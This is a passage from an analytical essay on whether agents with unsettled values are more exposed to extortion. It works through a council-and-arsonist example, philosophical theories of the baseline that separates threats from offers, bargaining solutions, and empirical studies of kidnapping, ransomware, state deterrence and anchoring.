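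Allies may deter some of these threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threateners may avoid harming things that several powerful parties value, since all of them might retaliate. Threatening things that few people value is safer for the threatener, because most people won't care. An undecided council that takes unusual theories seriously may therefore have to defend some things alone. The essay suggests that general disapproval of extortion would help, because outsiders could then object to a threat even if they didn't care about what it would destroy.

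The threatener still has to find out which theories his target takes seriously. If a charity divides its spending in proportion to its credences, anyone can estimate those credences from its accounts. A charity that maximises expected choiceworthiness may put all its money into one cause, which reveals much less about the other causes it thinks might matter. The proportional rule limits how much a threatener can gain by exploiting each theory, but it may also show him which theories to try.

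### Targets that matter on almost any view

A threatener doesn't need this list if he can threaten something his target will value whatever it decides. Suppose he threatens to destroy 80 units of the council's money. The council could use that money under any of its theories, so it would pay up to 80 whether or not it had finished deliberating. Indecision affects how much the council would pay only when its theories disagree about the value of what is threatened.

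Resources are one such target, since money, land and staff are useful for most purposes. Suffering is another, because almost every moral theory counts it as bad. If the arsonist threatened to hurt the council's staff, the proportional rule would no longer limit the ransom to 15, because the representatives of all three theories would want to prevent the attack and might together spend the whole 50.

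Survival may be the most widely valued thing a threat can target. Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* quotes Frankfurt's suggestion that something entirely indifferent to its own condition may not really be a person. An agent also has to survive to pursue whatever it eventually decides to value. Ford (2026) quotes Payne's description of "easy deterrence" thinkers, who expect threats against an opponent's society to work reliably because anyone with a little common sense will want to preserve their own society.

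NIPP disputes that any universal rule governs how people weigh costs and benefits, and Strategic Command's examples support its doubts. Before the Second World War, many senior Japanese officers knew that they would probably lose a war with the United States. Japan's leaders attacked anyway because they thought losing their country's international standing would be worse than a long war. Strategic Command also warns that terrorist groups and similar adversaries may own little that anyone can threaten, and may see violence as a benefit in itself. So a threatener can make a good guess that an unfamiliar target values survival and resources, but can't be sure.

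He may have to rely on such guesses if his target's values haven't formed yet. A newly elected council that has never thought about its forest gives him no figure like 106 to aim at, but it already has a treasury, employees and a building. Unformed values therefore tend to redirect threats towards these things rather than prevent them. (The arsonist might also lead the council to start caring about the forest by threatening it, but then the threat would be creating the value that it needed.)

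Only an undecided agent can be coerced by a threat to cut off its deliberation. Suppose a developer offers the council 200 for the forest. If the council has to choose now, it should sell, because the forest's weighted value is only 106. If it can finish its inquiry first, it will keep the forest under theory B and sell it under theories A and C, for an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200 = 280. Finishing the inquiry is therefore worth 80 more than the 200 from selling now. If the arsonist could permanently end the inquiry by burning the records, the council should be willing to pay him up to 80 not to, while a council that had already decided would pay nothing. The inquiry is worth protecting only if it could change what the council does. If the developer offered 1,200, the council would sell under every theory, and the arsonist would gain nothing by threatening the records.

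## Can an undecided agent tell a threat from an offer?

A by-law against giving in to threats would cover the council's money, staff and records as well as its forest, but the clerk who opens the post has to know which letters it applies to. An arsonist's letter is easy to classify. It is harder to classify a letter from a neighbour who has patrolled the forest for fires for years without asking for anything, and who now says he will stop unless the council pays him 20 for the coming year.

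Suppose the forest has a 50% chance of burning down this year if nobody patrols it, and no chance if he does. If the council values the forest at 106, his work is worth 53 to it. Suppose the work costs him 5. If he owes the council this work, perhaps because his family got its land cheaply in return for keeping watch, he is threatening to break an obligation, but if he has been doing the council a favour, he is offering to sell something he used to give away.

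### Why a threat needs a baseline

An agent can't tell a threat from an offer by the wording alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that both have the same form: the speaker will bring about some consequence if and only if the listener does a certain thing. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life".

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the listener likes less with a baseline, the situation against which we judge whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. People who keep their wallets don't normally get shot, so the robber is making a threat. People who don't pay a travel agent don't normally get a holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer. The outcome the council likes less is an unguarded forest, so it needs to know whether the baseline includes the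 neighbour's patrols.

In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and Kiener describes the example Nozick used to separate the two. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a usual morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's rule is to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

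Under the same rule, the council could classify the neighbour's letter as a threat without deciding whether he owes the patrols, because he has always done them and the council would prefer them to continue free of charge. But the rule seems too broad, since anyone who stopped doing a long-standing favour would count as making a threat. Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline on similar grounds. In an example from *Coercion: Frankfurt*, a 2026 lecture handout, a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Nozick's rule also requires the recipient to have a preference. A council that was sure the forest had no value wouldn't care which baseline applied, and one whose values had not yet formed might have no preference.

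Using only the statistical baseline would be simpler, but a threatener could manipulate it. An arsonist could burn an acre every week without explanation, then offer to skip a week for 20.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests comparing a proposal with what the proposer would do if simply pursuing their own goals. Alice would never spend $500 to destroy Bob's money for its own sake, so her demand is extortion. If the neighbour would patrol anyway to protect his own barn, his letter is extortion too, but if he would rather stay in bed, it is an offer. This test ignores obligations, so it would also count as an offer a man charging to keep a promise he would rather break, or a slave owner charging to stop beatings he enjoys.

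David Zimmerman proposed asking how the recipient would fare without the proposer's interference. The Stanford entry gives the example of an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman counts this offer as coercive because the worker could do better if the employer left him alone. By this test, the neighbour's letter would be coercive if he had bought the only track into the forest and kept the council's wardens off it.

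### Wertheimer's moral baseline

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) became the standard defence of a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the speaker will make the listener worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

*Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* (Wertheimer, 1983) illustrates an earlier version of this test with a patient who brings a $1,000,000 malpractice suit. The other side offers $200,000 to settle and threatens a long trial if he refuses. The patient may feel he has no choice, but the settlement is voluntary because threatening to defend a lawsuit is not wrongful. For the council's by-law, wrongfulness is the most important part of the test, because the council can refuse weak threats as well as overwhelming ones.

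This account handles the slave owner and the merchant well, but to apply it the council must know what the neighbour owes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a similarly difficult case, in which a man finds a stranger drowning and demands an exorbitant fee for an easy rescue. His demand is a threat if he owes her the rescue, and otherwise a very hard bargain.

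### What a wrong answer costs

If the neighbour's offer is fair and the council rejects it as extortion, the council saves 20 but loses patrols worth 53, so the mistake costs it 33. If he is threatening to withhold something he owes and the council pays, it loses 20 and may encourage others to make similar threats. Suppose those threats would cost it another 100. If *h* is the council's credence that he owes the patrols, and he really will stop if it refuses, then paying has an expected cost of 20 + 100*h* and refusing costs 53. The council should therefore pay if *h* is below 0.33.

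An opponent who knows this can exploit it. Suppose a contractor has agreed to clear the council's firebreaks and now wants an extra 20 to do it. If the contract is clear, the council will refuse. But if he finds an ambiguous clause, or claims to remember a conversation that changed the terms, he may be able to lower the council's credence that he owes the work without the extra payment to 30%. The council will then pay him, even though it still thinks he may well be cheating. He therefore has an incentive to look for obligations the council is unsure about, or to create doubt about clear ones.

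The council could refuse every doubtful demand, but it would then lose the patrols if the neighbour was being honest. If it accepted such demands only some of the time, as Yudkowsky would with an unfair split, it would still lose some fair trades.

### Why extortion can look like trade

According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Suppose Alice has no button but owns a spare part worth $10,000 to Bob, and she asks $1,000 for it. If he doesn't buy it, she will have to pay $500 to dispose of it.

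| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion: Bob pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Extortion: Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | −$500 | −$10,000 |
| Trade: Bob buys the part | +$1,000 | +$9,000 |
| Trade: Bob refuses and Alice disposes of the part | −$500 | 0 |

In both cases, agreement leaves Alice $1,500 better off than failure and Bob $9,000 better off. The two cases are identical under a theory of bargaining based only on those differences. They differ when compared with what happens if Alice never approaches Bob. He would then gain and lose nothing, which is better for him than either result of the extortion but no better than turning down the spare part.

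This comparison also helps explain why extortion and trade have different effects on other people. People want to attract traders and avoid extortionists. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to extortion encourages more of it, whereas successful bargaining encourages more trade.

As a rough test based on this, the council could ask whether it would be better off if the neighbour had never lived there. It probably wouldn't, since it has had years of free patrols, so his letter looks like an offer. But if the council dismissed its own warden because he promised to keep watch, his arrival may have left it worse off.

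### Bargaining from a milder fallback

Another approach is to change how the parties bargain so that threats gain them less, whether or not they agree on what anyone owes. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explores this, starting from a bargaining method called the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value. Under this method, each side chooses a fallback strategy in case talks fail. The two sides then do whatever produces the most money in total and split the improvement over the fallback equally.

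The two sides split any improvement over their fallbacks equally, so each does best with the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus its opponent's. This rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If Alice's fallback is to press her button, leaving it alone saves the two of them $10,500 in total, or $5,250 each. Bob therefore ends up paying Alice $4,750, nearly half his money, not to press it.

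The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so any other solution must violate at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the axiom that having more options never lowers a player's payoff. In Chicken, fitting a steering wheel to a car that never had one hurts its driver, because her opponent can start demanding that she swerve sometimes. Similarly, Bob might pay a lot to someone who couldn't help destroying his money, but refuse to pay someone who could simply choose not to destroy it.

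Diffractor proposes that each side's fallback should be its best response to the other side's fallback, not an action chosen to hurt the other side. Alice gains nothing by pressing the button, so she will leave it alone if talks fail. A deal then offers no improvement over the fallback for them to split, so Bob pays nothing.

The neighbour still gets paid, because his best response if talks fail is to stop patrolling. The patrols are worth 53 to the council and cost him 5, which leaves 48 to split. He gets half of that plus his costs, or 29, which is more than he asked for. The council can calculate this figure without deciding whether he owes it anything, but he gets the same 29 even if he promised to patrol for free. The method removes the reward for inventing threats but still lets people profit from threatening to break promises, unless a court would enforce the promise and so change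 what happens when talks fail.

Diffractor admits two large gaps in the proposal. First, a game may have many possible fallbacks of this kind, with no obvious way to choose among them. In Chicken, either driver can go straight while the other swerves, and both of these outcomes have the same total payoff as both drivers swerving. If one of them is the fallback, there is no improvement to split, so the choice of fallback determines each driver's payoff. Second, with more than two players, it is unclear how much a group could get on its own, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

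One commenter objects that if agents can adopt any policy they like, a driver may really commit herself to going straight if talks fail, so it is a mistake to assume that only the milder fallbacks are realistic. He also points out that agents would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, though he doesn't consider this a strong objection. Suppose an arsonist comes to enjoy fires just enough that burning the forest is worth 1 to him. Burning it is now his best response if talks fail. Sparing the forest saves the council 106 and costs him 1, so they split the remaining 105 equally, and he ends up with 53.5, more than half of what the forest is worth to the council. An agent whose values were still forming would have the same incentive to develop tastes that hurt other people.

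### Refusing to deal with people who threaten

The philosopher David Gauthier also wanted to keep threats out of bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral, because others will otherwise refuse to cooperate with them. His bargainers must start from a position that respects what he calls the Lockean proviso, which forbids making others worse off than they would be with no interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off oneself by the same measure. The proviso therefore forbids pushing someone into a pond but allows leaving a stranger to drown.

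By this standard, the neighbour is making an offer, since without him the forest would have had no patrols. If he had promised the patrols as part of a fair bargain, Gauthier would expect him to keep his word. But the man who charges a fortune for an easy rescue is also making an offer. A council that thinks people owe each other easy rescues will reject this baseline, so Gauthier hasn't avoided the question of what people owe each other.

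Gauthier argues that threats have no place in rational bargaining because nobody would carry them out if talks failed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this strange, because Gauthier elsewhere relies on people being able to bind themselves to act against their immediate interests. People who can bind themselves to keep agreements can presumably also bind themselves to carry out threats. Carlsmith has more sympathy for Gauthier's other argument, that people would do better if everyone committed in advance not to threaten each other. But he thinks it leaves open when and from what position they are supposed to commit.

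Carlsmith also doubts that rational agents would all settle on the proviso. He imagines a strong man, Big, who has been beating a weaker man, Little, to make him grow vegetables. Big offers to stop if Little will work voluntarily. Little could commit to refusing any deal that takes the beatings as its starting point, but Big could equally commit to refusing any deal that doesn't. Gauthier would need some further reason to favour Little's commitment. If Big gains more from the beatings than from a fair agreement, he may not bargain at all.

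The refusal to cooperate also deters only people who want cooperation. It might deter a neighbour who hopes to do business with the council for years, but not an arsonist who plans to take the money and leave.

### How much the council has to agree on

The council may still be able to agree on a baseline without settling its ultimate values. Wertheimer says his test only specifies a structure, which people can fill in with a narrow or a broad idea of what is wrongful. Judges in contract cases have no ready-made definition of a wrongful threat, so they work out standards case by case, using earlier decisions and general moral principles. The council's three theories disagree about trees, but all of them may imply that people should keep their promises. What the neighbour owes could then depend on what his family agreed to when it bought the land, which someone can look up.

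Psychiatry uses a moral baseline in much the same way. *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment* (Khalid and Brendel, 2024) describes an account on which a clinician coerces a patient by telling her that if she refuses care, she will lose a freedom she has a right to. To apply this account, the clinician has to know the patient's rights but doesn't need a complete theory of what makes a life go well.

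What people owe can still depend on what is valuable. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, notes that some philosophers want the moral baseline to depend on what maximises utility as well as on people's prior rights. On that view, the neighbour might owe the patrols even if he never promised them. Under theory B, the patrols would cost him 5 and save 500 on average. Under theory A, they would save only 5, which is what they cost him, and under theory C they would save nothing. A council that thought he had a duty only under theory B would have a credence of 0.1 that his letter was a threat, and further study of the forest could change that figure.

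People who agree about rights can still disagree about blackmail. Suppose someone threatens to report a councillor's crime unless she votes his way. He is entitled to report it, so he isn't proposing to violate her rights. Kiener describes a view on which the threat is still illegitimate, because the blackmailer has tied a permissible act to an unrelated demand.

The council could avoid some of these disputes by basing its by-law on the coercer's methods. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces the need for a baseline to theories that define coercion by how the target's situation changes. The Stanford entry describes an alternative that focuses on the coercer's use of force, violence or threats of them. A by-law against paying anyone who threatens force or the destruction of property would cover the arsonist and leave the council free to haggle with the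 neighbour. It wouldn't stop the contractor with the ambiguous clause, so the council would also need a rule about paying people extra to do what they may already have promised.

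## Do targets that might give way attract more threats?

A contractor who gets an extra 20 out of the council because of one doubtful clause also learns something about how readily the council gives way, and so does anyone who hears about the payment. Whether the payment attracts more threats depends on how much a threatener can learn from a concession and on what he loses if the target refuses.

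### How probing works

Suppose an arsonist can't tell what kind of council he is dealing with. He thinks there is a 50% chance that it is firm and never pays, a 30% chance that it is cautious and will pay 10 but no more, and a 20% chance that it is soft and will pay up to 100. Burning the whole forest would cost him 30. If he threatens to do so and demands 100, he can expect to make

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4,

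so he doesn't try.

He could instead threaten a single acre, which would cost him only 5 to burn, and demand 10. That earns him 2.5 on average. If the council pays, he knows that it isn't firm, and the chance that it is soft rises from 20% to 40%. Threatening the whole forest is now worth

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 22.

By conceding 10, the council has made itself worth threatening for 100.

A soft council that foresees this might refuse the small demand to look firm, even if the acre is worth 15 to it. But if every soft council refused, the arsonist would conclude from a payment that the council was only cautious, and he wouldn't come back. A soft council could then safely pay. In equilibrium, soft councils pay 45% of the time. After a payment, there is a 23% chance that the council is soft, which is just low enough that the arsonist only breaks even by demanding 100, and he does so one time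 in 20.

To bluff like this, a council has to know that it is soft. An undecided council may not know what it would pay for the whole forest, and may answer each demand on its merits. The arsonist learns less from its answers, because it may change its mind. That makes it less dangerous for the council to pay, but also makes a refusal less likely to deter him. Suppose there is an even chance that the council reconsiders everything between one letter and the next, which puts the arsonist back to his original odds. After a payment, the chance that the council is soft is now 30%, and threatening the forest is worth 9 to him instead of 22. But while a council with fixed views that refused to pay 10 will refuse again, this one has a 25% chance of paying next time. Counting what he might demand afterwards, that is just enough to make a second small threat worthwhile.

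### When no single step is worth resisting

A threatener can also take what he wants a little at a time. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade. Whenever the parent pauses to consider whether this is any different, the child goes a little deeper, and soon he is swimming.

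Suppose the council's neighbour moves his fence every year and takes a strip of forest worth 1. A lawsuit would cost 5, so no single strip is worth suing over, but after 20 years the council has lost 20. If one lawsuit would stop him for good, the council should sue in the first year. But it has to predict that he will keep going, and he can always claim that this strip is the last.

An agent with no fixed rate of exchange between its values can also lose through a series of trades, none of which is clearly a mistake by itself. Suppose the council gives trees a weight of somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and gives money the rest. A developer presses it to give up a grove that scores 11 for trees in return for a fund that scores 10 for money. Agreeing isn't clearly a mistake, because the fund is better at some of the weights and the grove at others. A year later, he presses the council to exchange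 the fund for a grove that scores 9. Agreeing isn't clearly a mistake this time either, but it leaves the council with a worse grove than the one it started with. The council could avoid this by refusing anything clearly worse than something it has already given up. It would need good records to follow this rule, but could do so without settling how much trees matter.

### Evidence from kidnapping

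Researchers have studied whether concessions encourage threats, most closely in the case of kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared kidnappings of people from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which publicly refuse to make concessions; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler's summary that a government that buys back one hostage can expect to lose about one more.

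The groups differed less in practice than in their stated policies. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

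The United States has had a policy of refusing concessions since 1973, but in the earlier period, kidnappers of Americans got concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from the ten countries that reportedly pay. Jenkins suggests that other governments sometimes made concessions to free Americans. The Reagan administration also secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and kidnappers there took more people during the sales. Kidnappers may therefore have doubted that the United States would follow its policy. Some had no reason to care about the policy because they wanted publicity, or money from families or companies.

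Other researchers doubt that paying makes a country's citizens more likely to be kidnapped. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counts 1,185 Western hostages since 2001. The United States had the most (225), followed by Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). The report finds no clear link between these totals and ransom policy. Jenkins describes a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton that found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens. They concluded that kidnappers mostly take whoever they happen to have the chance to take.

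Totals like these are weak evidence against deterrence, because they don't account for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. Americans might have been kidnapped even more often if their government had paid. The findings could also be consistent if ransoms encourage kidnapping in general and kidnappers take anyone they can. In that case, a government that pays endangers other countries' citizens as well as its own. But this doesn't fully explain why Brandt and colleagues found increases linked to each group's own concessions, and Jenkins thinks reconciling the studies will take more detailed work.

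The evidence is clearer on what happens to hostages after they are taken. New America reports that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Jenkins thinks hostility to the United States explains part of the difference. Even so, a policy of refusal may reduce the number of kidnappings while making each one more dangerous.

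A run of kidnappings in Brazil looks most like the arsonist's probing. In September 1969, urban guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. It released 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. Jenkins thinks the government's willingness to comply encouraged more kidnappings and larger demands. But the government also made mass arrests after each release, and the guerrillas eventually lost.

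Refusing kidnappers' demands didn't end kidnapping in Uruguay or Argentina. Uruguay rejected a demand to release 150 prisoners, and the kidnappings continued, many of them for publicity and with no demand. When Argentina's government refused to make concessions, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions.

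### Evidence from ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. Many criminals now steal the data and threaten to publish it, with or without locking the files. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, using records from the police and from a firm that helps victims respond. Of the 119 victims that paid, at least nine (7.6%) then received a further demand. One manufacturer paid €6,000, was immediately asked for another €4,500, and paid that too. Another victim paid €10,000, then learned that this covered only one server and that the full ransom was about €1.3 million. It refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery.

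Most of the victims in these nine cases had no usable backups, so they were in a poor position to refuse. But further demands were rare, and none of the victims that paid suffered another attack within a year. Meurs and colleagues suggest that criminals want to protect a reputation for keeping their word, since future victims won't pay if paying doesn't end the demands. Reputation can therefore restrain someone who threatens many targets, but not an arsonist who plans to threaten one council and disappear.

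Criminals do seem to probe victims during negotiations. Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 transcripts of talks between criminals and victims. No victim paid after ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid after more than 100. Discounts also became more common and larger as talks went on, which fits a theory that attackers lower the price gradually to learn what a victim will pay. But victims that intend to pay have more reason to keep talking. In the police and company records, longer negotiations were less likely to end in payment once Meurs and colleagues adjusted for other differences between victims.

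Surveys by security companies give much higher figures for further demands. Proofpoint (2026) reports that 37% of organisations that paid a ransom faced additional demands. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 953 security professionals in 12 countries. SecurityWeek's *It Doesn’t Pay to Pay* describes a 2022 survey by Cybereason in which 80% of organisations that had paid suffered a second attack. Half of those paid again, most of them more than before.

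These companies sell protection against ransomware, and the figures don't show how often criminals return to victims that refuse. ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times, even after paying* reports a Barracuda Networks survey in which victims paid a ransom in 32% of cases overall and in 37% of cases among organisations attacked two or more times. The difference is small, and paying may not be what caused the repeat attacks, since weak defences could lead to both more attacks and more payments.

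The growth of data theft may explain some of the gap between Meurs and colleagues' figure and the later surveys. A victim can test whether a decryption key works but can't check whether a criminal has deleted every copy of a stolen file. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that police who took down the LockBit gang in 2024 found it still had data it had promised to delete. Coveware, which advises victims, says that only 15% of its clients now pay when criminals have stolen data without locking any files.

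Criminals have adapted by looking for victims with more to lose. One gang went after prominent law firms and threatened to publish their clients' records. The firms' payments helped raise the average ransom in Coveware's cases to about $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost three times the previous quarter's average. A target can therefore attract threats without any record of giving way.

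Some governments have tried to make refusal automatic. The Record describes a North Carolina law that bars public agencies from paying ransoms and restricts them from communicating with attackers. The limit on communication makes the agencies harder to reach with a threat, as Schelling recommended. But Jenkins notes that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect.

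The studies measure whether targets that pay, or are known to pay, face more demands. None of them concerns agents with unsettled values. The governments presumably knew that they wanted their citizens back, and the companies knew that they wanted their files. The results therefore apply to an undecided council only if threateners treat its indecision as a sign that it will pay. An arsonist has good reason to read indecision that way if he knows that the council maximises expected choiceworthiness, because it will then pay up to 106. He has less reason if he expects the council to argue past his deadline.

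### When states haven't said what they would defend

Relations between states provide closer cases, because governments often haven't decided how much a distant ally matters to them. Scholars have long disputed whether a state that backs down in one crisis invites another. Schelling thought a reputation for standing firm was one of the few things worth fighting over.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that states rarely acquire a reputation for weakness among their rivals. People tend to attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they like to circumstances, so they attribute a rival's welcome retreat to the situation and don't assume the rival will retreat again. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly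 let his ultimatums over Berlin lapse, but Western officials still took his later threats seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of disputes between states, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo instead found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Studies like this have to separate the effect of backing down from the effect of being weak, which may cause states both to back down and to be challenged.

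If Press is right, a past retreat should matter little to an undecided state. Its indecision is still a problem, because rivals can count its ships and aircraft but can't assess its interest in a territory until it has decided what that interest is. Two wars are often blamed on this kind of uncertainty.

In January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Philippines, leaving out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war to defend the South. Acheson's critics said he had invited the attack. But he had also said that countries outside the perimeter could look to the United Nations if they resisted an attack, and General Douglas MacArthur had publicly described a similar line the year before. Soviet records show that North Korea's leader, Kim Il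 Sung, had been asking Stalin since 1949 to approve an invasion. When Stalin agreed, he cited a changed international situation, including the communist victory in China. Historians still disagree about whether Acheson's speech influenced Stalin.

In July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered near Kuwait, Saddam Hussein met the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the transcript Iraq released, she told him the United States had "no opinion" on Arab disputes such as his border disagreement with Kuwait. Iraq invaded eight days later, and a US-led coalition drove it out. Glaspie said the transcript left out her warnings that the dispute had to be settled peacefully. Her own report of the meeting, made public years later, records both her neutrality on the border and her insistence on a peaceful settlement. Her defenders add that no ambassador could have threatened war without instructions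 from Washington.

It isn't clear that either remark caused an invasion, or that a plain warning would have prevented one. But in both cases, the United States fought for something it hadn't publicly promised to defend. If the attackers took its silence for indifference, uncertainty about its values led to an attack without making it give way, and both sides suffered for the mistake.

### When ambiguity deters

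These cases also give a biased picture of ambiguity, because when it deters an attack, there is no invasion for people to write about. The best-known argument for keeping a response uncertain concerns Taiwan. A 1979 American law provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons but doesn't commit the United States to fight for it. Supporters of this policy, known as strategic ambiguity, say that it restrains both sides, because China has to consider that the United States might intervene, and Taiwan can't count on American help if it provokes a war by declaring independence. Richard Haass and David Sacks argued in 2020 that the policy was no longer enough to deter a much stronger China, and that the United States should say explicitly that it would respond to an attack.

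How well ambiguity deters depends on what the threatener loses if he meets resistance. Suppose an invader would gain 10 if nobody intervened and lose 100 if somebody did. A chance of intervention above about 9% is enough to deter him. The arsonist who threatens a single acre gains 10 if the council pays and loses only 5 if it refuses, so if we consider only that demand, the chance of refusal has to be above 67% to deter him. A target that is equally likely to resist or give way would therefore deter the invader but not the arsonist.

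A state that practises strategic ambiguity may have privately decided what it will do, and it can hint at its intentions when it needs to. An undecided agent can't adjust the impression it gives so easily, but it has no plans for a spy to discover. A rival can still test it with small steps, such as sending aircraft a little closer each month. Ambiguity is least useful against these steps because the rival loses so little if one fails. The council could therefore leave open how it would respond to a large threat that would take a lot of resources to carry out, but it should decide early how to respond to small ones.

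## Can pressure change what an undecided agent comes to value?

When a rival tests an undecided council with small steps, the council may change its mind about both what is worth defending and whether to defend it. Someone with settled values can give in without changing what they value. If Bob pays Alice $1,000 to save the rest of his money, he is poorer, but money matters to him as much as it did before. A council still working out what its forest is worth could pay an arsonist and then, partly because it had paid, conclude that the forest is very valuable.

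Pressure that raises *L*, the target's loss from the penalty, or lowers *D*, its loss from complying, makes the target more willing to give in, and the change may outlast the threat. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, point out that anyone who controls others by punishment has to keep punishing. If people come to dislike the forbidden act, they avoid it without further threats.

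Pressure could change what an undecided agent values in at least three ways. The agent may anchor on the figure the threatener names, adapt its wants to what the threatener allows, or reason its way to whatever view makes giving in look right.

### Anchoring on the other side's figure

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be truthful. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. But nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless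 trackball, so they knew which of the two they preferred even though they didn't know what either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a shopper would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the average wine for $25, her values don't determine her answer. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she has a precedent. The rare wine must now be worth more than $25 to her, and her later choices will look orderly even though the first was arbitrary.

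A council that hasn't settled how much money trees are worth is in the same position. If it pays a threatener 50 to save one wood, it may later reason that a finer wood must be worth more than 50. This danger is separate from that of encouraging other threateners, because it would arise even if nobody else heard about the payment.

In a second experiment, 132 people, most of them students, listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40, and those who had heard no figure wanted 44. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though everyone knew what the noise was like.

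Discussion might not help either. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to be paid to hear the noise, with all bids visible to the group. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with a higher figure kept bidding higher. Councillors who have all read the arsonist's letter could likewise agree on a figure that none of them would have chosen before reading it.

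The first figure seems to matter most. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, along with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the last noise, they had all heard the same three figures, but students who had started with 10 cents wanted 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 wanted 63. This suggests that a council should write down its own estimate before anyone makes a demand.

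Anchoring may change prices more than values. When 90 students used three digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, those with high numbers wanted $5.76 to hear a longer noise and those with low numbers wanted $3.55. Ariely and colleagues then had them rank the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The digits had no detectable effect on the ranking. A ransom demand might similarly change the price the council puts on old forests without changing its opinion of them, which would be enough for an arsonist who wants money.

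Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, in a paper quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported failing to replicate the original work, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the data from that replication were entirely consistent with the original work. An arbitrary number therefore probably affects what people will pay less than the keyboard prices suggest.

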